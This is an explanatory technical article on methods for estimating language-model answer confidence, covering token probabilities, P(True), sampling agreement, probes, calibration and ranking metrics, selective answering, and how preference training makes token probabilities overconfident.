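# Four ways to get a confidence score from a language model: token probabilities, stated estimates, sampling agreement and trained probes

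## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader who cannot check an answer has little way to tell whether it is right. A program can use a good score to hold back doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Researchers get these scores from four main sources: the probabilities a model computes as it writes, the confidence it states when asked, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, and the activations inside its network.

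A user asks a model "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" and it answers "1869". Each of the four methods can score this answer, and the scores here are only illustrative. A token-probability method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up "1869" and gets 0.82. For a stated estimate, which the literature calls "verbalized confidence", the user asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "90%". To measure sampling agreement, the user asks the question twenty times, and if fourteen of the answers are 1869, the score is 0.7. A trained probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers the network computed at the end of the answer and turns them into a score, here 0.77.

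Stated confidence and sampling agreement work from text alone, so they run on any chatbot. However, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that measuring agreement takes more computation than producing the original answer. Token probabilities require access to the model's output probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) places these methods between black-box access (text only) and white-box access (the whole network). A probe has the most requirements, because its builder must be able to read the network's activations and must have a set of questions on which someone has already marked the model's answers right or wrong. Once built, the probe used by Yang and colleagues takes less computation to run than generating a single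 token, by their estimate.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given all the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

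The system then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product over the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model splits "1869" into "18" and "69" and gives them probabilities of 0.92 and 0.89, their product is about 0.82, as in the example. Because the draws are random, the same question can get a different answer on the next run, and sampling agreement depends on that variation.

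A language model's network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long, at every token position. Each of these vectors is called a hidden state. The last layer's hidden state at the current position determines the logits, so token probabilities are one way of reading the hidden states, trained to predict text. A probe is another way of reading them, trained to predict correctness instead. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

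The meaning of a model's token probabilities depends on its training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text, so its probabilities estimate how that kind of text continues. They track the truth to the extent that the text does. Developers then usually train the base model on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that on human preferences. A common method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. People may prefer answers whose probabilities are inaccurate, so this stage can change how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Findings on base models therefore do not automatically apply to chatbots. This matters for older work such as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*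 (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that introduced two of the standard methods and used base models almost entirely.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judging a method requires, for each of many answers, the score $s_i$ and a correctness label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The label may come from a grading rule such as an exact match with a reference answer, from software tests, or from another model acting as judge. Most benchmarks already supply these labels, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that developers have little excuse for leaving confidence out of their results. They checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures, though they offer this as an illustration and say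 they may have missed isolated cases.

A score has good calibration if it matches the frequency of right answers: of all answers scored 0.8, about 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally; in the present notation it reads

$$P(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

This is a property of a collection of answers and never of one. A finite test set seldom contains many answers with exactly the same score, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar score. In each bin it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the mean score, and it weights the gaps by bin size:

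$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is a separate matter: how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random right answer, with score $s^+$, scores higher than a random wrong one, with score $s^-$, where a tie counts half:

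$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A method that assigned 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but be badly calibrated.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, responds to both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between score and label, so lower is better:

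$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty for a score $s$ is $p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2$, which is smallest at $s = p$. Statisticians call a measure a strictly proper scoring rule when, as here, only the true probability gives the best expected result. ECE is not a strictly proper scoring rule.

### Two scorers

Six of the ten answers are right. Scorer A gives every answer 0.6. Scorer B gives each right answer 0.9 and each wrong answer 0.3.

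| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall into two bins. Its scores are 0.1 too low on the right answers and 0.3 too high on the wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. A has the lower ECE, but its score reflects only the model's overall accuracy and can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. B gives the right answer the higher score in every pair, while A gives both answers the same score.

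The result also holds in a much larger sample. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and a scorer that always gave 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested real models and found that ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated for some methods.

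Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of B's answers go into a single bin, the mean score is 0.66 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE drops to 0.06, a third of its former value, although no score has changed. Papers also choose bins differently, so their ECE values may not be comparable. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each.

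The Brier score hides less, because it splits into interpretable parts. Group the answers by score, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, all with score $s_k$, of which a share $a_k$ is right, and let $\bar a$ be the accuracy over all $N$ answers. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (s_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

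Reliability is the squared gap between score and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when the score separates groups of answers whose accuracies differ. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right on the test set, so no scorer can change it. For A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24. For B it is 0.042 − 0.24 + 0.24, so resolution cancels uncertainty and only the small error from B's poor scale remains. The identity is exact when all answers in a group share one score, but only approximate when bins contain similar scores. The right form of the split has been in dispute since the meteorologist Allan Murphy proposed his. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) offers an exact alternative that compares the scores with a recalibrated version of themselves.

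The uncertainty term is also a reason not to compare Brier scores between test sets. If a model is right 95% of the time, a scorer that always gives 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475. That is almost as good as B's score, even though the constant scorer's AUROC is only 0.5.

### Selective answering

B's advantage becomes practical once the system may decline to answer. In selective answering the system keeps the answers whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and withholds the rest. If it keeps $N_\tau$ of $N$ answers, the coverage and the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers it keeps, are

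$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N_\tau}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } s_i \ge \tau}{N_\tau}$$

With B's scores, a threshold of 0.5 keeps six answers, all of them right, so coverage is 60% and risk is zero. Keeping eight answers means including two wrong ones, which raises the risk to 25%. At full coverage the risk is 40%. No threshold helps with A's scores, because any threshold keeps either all the answers or none, and picking answers at random leaves the risk at 40% on average.

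No score could do better than B here. As *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) explains, a perfect ranking has zero risk until coverage reaches the model's accuracy, and after that only wrong answers are left to add. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. The average risk over the ten possible coverage levels is 0.113 for B and 0.4 for A. Since even a perfect ranking has some area under its curve, the 2018 paper subtracts that minimum, which leaves B with an excess of zero. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at fixed coverages of 80% and 90%, which is closer to the choice an operator faces.

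Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration, because it ignores whether the scores match how often the answers are correct. An operator who calculates the expected loss from errors does need scores that are real probabilities. But an operator who only wants to send the least reliable fifth of the answers to a human reviewer can use B as it stands, though not A.

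### Confidence in an answer and confidence in an ability

Everything so far concerned an answer the model had already given. How likely the model is to get a question right at all is a different quantity, and with random draws the two come apart. Suppose a model gives the right year for the Suez Canal in 70% of runs. Its ability on that question is 0.7 whatever it wrote this time, while "1869" is simply right, and a run that ended in "1859" would be simply wrong. Yang and colleagues define the ability as the model's expected accuracy on question $x$,

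$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[C(x, \hat y)\bigr]$$

where $\hat y$ is an answer drawn from the model $f$ and $C$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The ideal score for a single answer is therefore 1 or 0, and the ideal score for the ability is $\mu$. For a score $s$ that depends on the question alone, the expected Brier penalty against single answers works out as

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - C)^2\bigr] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

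At $\mu = 0.7$ a perfect estimate of the ability still incurs a penalty of 0.21, purely because individual runs differ.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues distinguished two confidence scores. P(True) is the probability the model puts on "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. P(IK), for "I know", comes from a classifier that is given only the question. They cautioned that such a classifier might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model knows the answer.

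The right target for a confidence score depends on its use. Deciding whether to show a user an answer requires the chance that this particular answer is correct, while deciding how many attempts to make at a problem requires the model's chance of solving it. Yang and colleagues tested the second use on a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, where they predicted the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. One of their predictors was the actual correctness of a single sampled answer, which is a perfect confidence score for that answer. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, this predictor's mean squared error grew from 0.054 at one attempt to 0.154 at 64. The error of a probe they had trained on expected accuracy fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same range.

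Mixing up the two targets can also make a method look better than it is. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, one scorer used each question's difficulty and ignored the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. (The Brier score is the leftover term $\mu(1-\mu)$, averaged over questions whose difficulty spreads evenly from 0 to 1.) Yet this scorer would give the same score to a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question. A high AUROC on a test set of mixed difficulty may therefore show only that a method can tell easy questions from hard ones.

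### Temperature scaling and the need for labels

A score that ranks well on a poor scale, as B's does, is open to repair. For token probabilities the simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. If two options have logits of 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.95 at $T = 1$, 0.82 at $T = 2$ and 0.998 at $T = 0.5$. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The "temperature" setting in chatbot services also divides the logits by $T$, but it is used to make the output more or less random, whereas here the aim is only to correct the reported probability.

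Guo and colleagues chose $T$ to maximize the probability that the network gave to the correct labels on held-out examples. This cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on one 110-layer image classifier, and in most of their tests, adjusting $T$ alone worked as well as or better than methods with many more parameters. These 2017 classifiers had a fixed list of possible outputs, which free-form answers lack.

Every recalibration method needs labels, because you can't tell from a score of 0.8 alone whether 80% or 50% of such answers are right. Someone has to mark a batch of answers and count. One such method, isotonic regression, fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones. Yang and colleagues apply it to stated confidence and P(True), two methods that otherwise need no training, and acknowledge that using labels turns them into trained methods. The marked answers must also resemble the ones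 to be scored later. Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution.

Recalibration can't separate answers that have the same score. Mapping B's 0.9 to 1 and its 0.3 to 0 would reduce its ECE on the ten answers to zero. A gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC stays at 0.5 no matter how many labels one collects.

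## Reading confidence from token probabilities

Token probabilities need the least extra computation of the four signals, because the model already computes them as it writes. But each token has its own probability, so a program has to combine them into a single score. The usual ways of combining them can give very different scores for the same answer.

### From several tokens to one score

A multiple-choice question with lettered options is the easy case. The answer is one token, and the score is the probability of the chosen letter. Since the model also puts some probability on tokens that are not options, a program can divide by the total for all the letters:

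$$s = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B}) + p(\text{C}) + p(\text{D})}$$

With probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the score for A is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67.

Most answers have more than one token. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the common scores are:

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.71 |
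| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.73 |
| Least likely token | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.5 |

The product is the probability of the whole text, and it shrinks as the text grows. A twenty-token answer has a product of only 0.36 even if each token has a probability of 0.95. The geometric mean, or length-normalized probability, corrects for length and gives this answer 0.95. Tao and colleagues used it as their token-probability score in their test of 80 models. Some papers report its reciprocal, called perplexity, for which lower values mean more confidence. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to a single improbable token, while the minimum depends only on the least probable one.

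Entropy uses the probabilities of the tokens the model did not write as well. At position $t$, with $v$ running over the vocabulary, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

The third token in the example had a probability of 0.5. With that probability fixed, the entropy is 1 bit if the other half belongs to a single token, but about 3.8 bits if it is spread evenly over fifty tokens. Entropy rises with uncertainty and is not limited to a range of 0 to 1, so it needs to be converted before it can serve as a confidence score.

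Many more variants exist. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 confidence methods on medical diagnosis. Ten of them are based on token probabilities, and the paper describes all ten using the same four steps: transform each token's probability, weight it, combine the results and transform the total. The methods' names can be misleading. For example, "maximum sequence probability" is the largest single token probability, so it would be 0.9 in the example above and would describe only the easiest token.

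### Likely wording and likely truth

All of these scores have the same main fault. They measure how likely the model was to write this particular text, and a fact can usually be put in several ways. Asked for the first president of the United States, a model might give "George Washington" a probability of 0.50, "Washington" 0.30 and "President Washington" 0.12. It has put 0.92 on the right man, yet the product score for its answer is at most 0.50, and only 0.12 if the random draw happens to pick the third wording. In symbols, the probability of a meaning $m$ is a sum over all the texts that express it:

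$$p(m \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, m} p(y \mid x)$$

A token score includes only one term of this sum, the probability of a single wording. This affects how answers rank as well as calibration, because the number of natural wordings differs from question to question. A wrong answer with only one usual wording can score higher than a right answer with five. Length normalization does not help, since it corrects for the number of tokens and not for the number of wordings.

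A second problem is that filler tokens can hide a low probability on the token that matters. In "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", only the year can be wrong. If six tokens of filler have a probability of 0.99 each and the year, as one token, has 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.87. Phrasing can also lower a score. A model may give its opening word a probability of 0.3 because it could as well have begun "It opened in", and the minimum then reflects uncertainty about phrasing. One method in the medical comparison, TokenSAR, gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. Even so, Ren and colleagues found the existing methods unstable on medical data, and they attributed the instability of the token-based ones partly to specialized terminology.

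Factors unrelated to the truth affect token probabilities even when the prompt lists the options. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated*, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions whose correct probabilities follow from the text, such as questions about dice rolls. They found that the identity, order and frequency of the words all affected the models' probabilities. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first of two options regardless of their likelihoods, and Llama-3.1-8B favoured the second.

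One remedy is to sample many answers and group them by meaning, which approximates the sum above. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues used such a measure in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and found base models remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions. For base models, then, the trouble seems to come more from scoring a single wording than from the model's distribution as a whole.

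### P(True)

P(True) gets around the wording problem by changing the question. The model first answers in the normal way. The program then writes a second prompt, which contains the original question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The model doesn't have to write anything more. The program reads the probabilities of the two possible verdicts at the next position and normalizes them:

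$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

If the verdicts have probabilities of 0.66 and 0.22, the score is 0.75.

"Washington" and "George Washington" now lead to the same verdict, so a right answer no longer loses probability to its paraphrases. The answer's length and filler words don't enter the formula. A small version of the spelling problem remains when the prompt asks for the word "True" or "False", because a vocabulary may hold separate tokens for "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants before comparing the totals for "True" and "False".

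The method misses errors that the model repeats when it checks its answer. A model that gives a popular myth as its answer, for example, will probably also rate that myth as true. The score also depends on the prompt used to get it, and training on human preferences can distort it, as it can any other token probability.

### Base models in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions, including the large BIG-Bench collection and MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects. When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, calibration did not noticeably correlate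 with accuracy, so a model could do poorly on a task and still give well-calibrated probabilities.

The format of the question mattered a great deal. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see the options before it chooses, because otherwise probability is split among paraphrases of the same answer. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not fix this. Option letters are limited because they only require the model to compare the listed answers, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right.

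The True/False format elicits that judgment directly. When Kadavath and colleagues paired each question with either its correct answer or a random wrong one, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder, because a model's wrong answers are ones it found plausible, whereas a random wrong option is often easy to dismiss. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for typical answers and was poorly calibrated.

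Putting twenty examples in the prompt improved calibration but did less to rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved results on short-answer tasks such as trivia and arithmetic, but helped less on programs and worked mathematics solutions. With these changes, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. The twenty examples came from the same test sets as the questions, so an operator would need answers to similar questions, already marked right or wrong, to reproduce the calibration.

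Later work by Tao and colleagues also found that larger models generally had better token-probability scores, this time in models that had undergone instruction and preference training. The gains levelled off within the Qwen3 family, where the 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive. The two smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, often came close to random guessing.

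P(True) has a more mixed record. Phalod tested five open models with up to 8 billion parameters on two multiple-choice sets and compared P(True) with scores computed from the text of each option. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, it raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's from 0.614 to 0.494. The AUROC of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means that its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones.

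The ARC gain is large partly because the baseline is weak. Its AUROC of 0.555 is barely better than chance, and it compares the geometric means of the options, which brings their scores closer together. If one three-token option has a product of 0.36 and the only other option has three tokens at 0.3 each, the first option gets 0.93 of the total using products but 0.70 using geometric means. The score based on products was often the better choice in Phalod's tests, and it needs no second pass through the model. Phalod concludes that P(True) is worth the extra computation only for some models and tasks. All five models are small by current standards, so the result doesn't show how well much larger models judge their own answers.

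### Answers after long reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. This makes the probability of the final answer almost useless as a score. If $r$ is a reasoning text and $a$ the final answer, the model's overall probability of giving that answer is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

The probabilities of the answer tokens give only the last factor, for the one reasoning text the model happened to write. Once that text ends with "8 − 7 = 1", the model does little more than copy the "1", so the token's probability is close to 1 whether or not subtracting was the right step. The uncertainty was in the choice of reasoning, which is part of the prompt by the time the model answers. A model that reasons its way to the right result in 60% of runs can therefore give its last token a probability of 0.999 in every run.

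Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in mathematics in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. The paper appears to be a retitled version of *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning whose abstract describes the same comparisons and main findings. Ma and colleagues used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the more difficult GSMHard. Some scores used only the tokens of the final answer, while others averaged over the whole text, including the reasoning. They also tested P(True) in two forms. The standard form sends the question and the full response through the model again. The in-place form needs less computation because it adds the True/False question to the end of the original output and reuses the earlier work.

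The table gives the ECE for two of the five models.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.824 | 0.350 | 0.958 | 0.810 |
| Answer tokens, arithmetic mean | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| Whole text, arithmetic mean | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| Whole text, geometric mean | 0.117 | 0.320 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
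| P(True), standard | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| P(True), in place | 0.030 | 0.465 | 0.027 | 0.168 |

For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer tokens equals the error rate on both sets, 0.042 on one and 0.190 on the other. This happens when every answer, right or wrong, scores almost exactly 1.

The arithmetic mean over the whole text had a lower ECE than either answer-only score in all 15 combinations of model and test set, and the geometric mean did in 13. Ma and colleagues tracked the average token probability through the responses of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The averages for right and wrong answers overlapped at first because many responses open with similar phrases. Later, the average tended to rise in responses that ended correctly and fall in the others. This gap built up from small differences over the response rather than from any single token.

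Ma and colleagues report calibration measures and Brier scores but not AUROC, so it is less clear how much this helps in telling right answers from wrong ones. The whole-text mean for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K has an ECE of only 0.006, but its Brier score is 0.039, and giving every answer a score of 0.958 would get 0.040. The ECE is therefore low mostly because the average token probability happens to be close to the model's accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain over a constant score is larger, 0.131 against 0.145. On GSMHard, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B drops to 35% and the ECE of the whole-text mean rises to 0.457, as one would expect of a score that stays high while the answers get worse.

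Recalibration can't make nearly identical scores useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, isotonic regression cut the ECE of the answer-token scores from 0.298 to 0.077. But the Brier score afterwards was 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.210 obtained by giving every answer a score equal to the model's accuracy.

P(True) did not reliably avoid the problem either. For Qwen3-4B and the distilled DeepSeek model, its ECE was close to that of the answer tokens on most datasets, perhaps because the verifier's input includes the same persuasive reasoning. (The accuracy figures for the DeepSeek model are probably too low, since it often answered in a format the grading program was not designed for.) The in-place form reduced the tokens to process by 88% on average and matched or beat the standard form in 10 of the 15 combinations, but it did clearly worse with both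 Llama models on GSMHard.

Monte Carlo dropout, which took the most computation of the methods in the study, had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, between 0.028 and 0.188. It keeps the response fixed, runs it through the model several times with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the predictions for the answer tokens vary. The measurements settled after about five passes, which take roughly five times the computation of one. Ma and colleagues used 100 marked examples to choose the share of the network to switch off for each combination, which gave the method an advantage over the untuned scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising that share from 10% to 15% increased the ECE on those examples from 0.159 to 0.510.

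### Which services return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits. Users of commercial models can read only whatever log probabilities the provider's API returns, usually in a field called "logprobs".

Anthropic lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models, but doesn't return token probabilities through it. The Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the "logprobs" response field as always empty. According to the English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings, so a program that requests the probabilities may get neither them nor an error message.

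At OpenAI, access to token probabilities depends on the model. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models of the GPT-5 series, yet reports getting some values from GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's model documentation, users cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the restriction on reasoning models still applies, the first two return no token probabilities, but the other three might with reasoning turned off.

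According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the OpenAI-compatible interface for Gemini models does not yet support the logprobs field. The reply does not cover Google's own interface.

Without these numbers, a user can't compute P(True) directly either, since it is itself a token probability. The user can estimate it roughly by asking for the verdict many times and counting how often the model answers "True", but this requires the extra computation that token probabilities avoid.

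## What training on human preferences does to token probabilities

The well-calibrated probabilities that Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 came from base models. The instruction and preference training that turns a base model into a chatbot tends to move token probabilities towards 0 and 1, raising the model's confidence scores more than its accuracy.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the first well-known measurement. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training (all training after the text-prediction stage), and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D with how often each letter was right. The base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. According to an appendix, the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the RLHF version 74.0%, so lost knowledge does not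 explain the change.

An ECE of 0.074 may understate the miscalibration, because OpenAI's plots cover all four letters of each question and not only the chosen one. Suppose a model always puts a probability of 1 on one letter and is right 86% of the time, close to base GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU as a whole. The chosen letters are off by 0.14 and the other three by about 0.047 each, so the average over all four is 0.07. Counting only the chosen letters, as most papers do, the model's ECE is 0.14. If OpenAI computed its ECE over the same letters as its plots, 0.074 is about what complete certainty on every question would produce.

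OpenAI did not say which MMLU questions it used, and it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. It also did not measure the stages of post-training separately, so the two plots cannot show whether training on instruction examples or on human preferences made calibration worse.

### Why a reward makes probabilities more extreme

In the usual form of RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$ according to how much people are likely to prefer it. They then train the language model $\pi$ to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the same model before this stage:

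$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

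where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the log odds shift by the difference in reward:

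$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first earns 1 more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first answer's weight becomes $0.6 \times e^2 \approx 4.43$ against 0.4 for the second, so its probability rises to about 0.92, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question. If people instead prefer the second answer by the same amount, its probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.83. Real training stops short of this optimum but shifts probabilities in the same direction.

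Under the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A language model that started out giving the two answers equal probability would end up giving that answer a probability of 0.88 with $\beta = 0.5$ and above 0.9999 with $\beta = 0.1$. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term preference collapse for cases where the model's probability of choosing an answer over another exceeds the share of people who prefer it. They argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

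Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common alternative to RLHF that trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, but has the same optimum. Its loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is $\beta$ times how far training has moved the log odds towards the preferred answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that the slope of this loss is never zero, so every pair keeps pushing $m$ upwards. If the same pair had many verdicts, 73% of them for one answer, the loss would have a minimum at $m = 1$. But a pair with a single verdict has no votes for the other answer, so only the end of training or the influence of other pairs limits how far $m$ rises.

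### When one temperature can undo the change

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by $T$. It restores the reference probabilities exactly if, on every question, the shift $(r(a)-r(b))/\beta$ equals $T-1$ times the original log odds. The difference in reward between two answers is then proportional to the reference model's log odds, so the reward adds no information beyond what the reference model already contained.

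In the example, training raised the log odds from 0.41 to 2.41, and $T = 5.93$ brings the probability from 0.92 back to 0.6. Suppose the reference gave 0.9 to the first answer on a second question with the same reward difference. Training raises that to 0.985, and $T = 5.93$ lowers it to 0.67 instead of 0.9. A temperature between 5.93 and the one that would restore 0.9 could get the average right, but it would leave the first question overconfident and the second underconfident.

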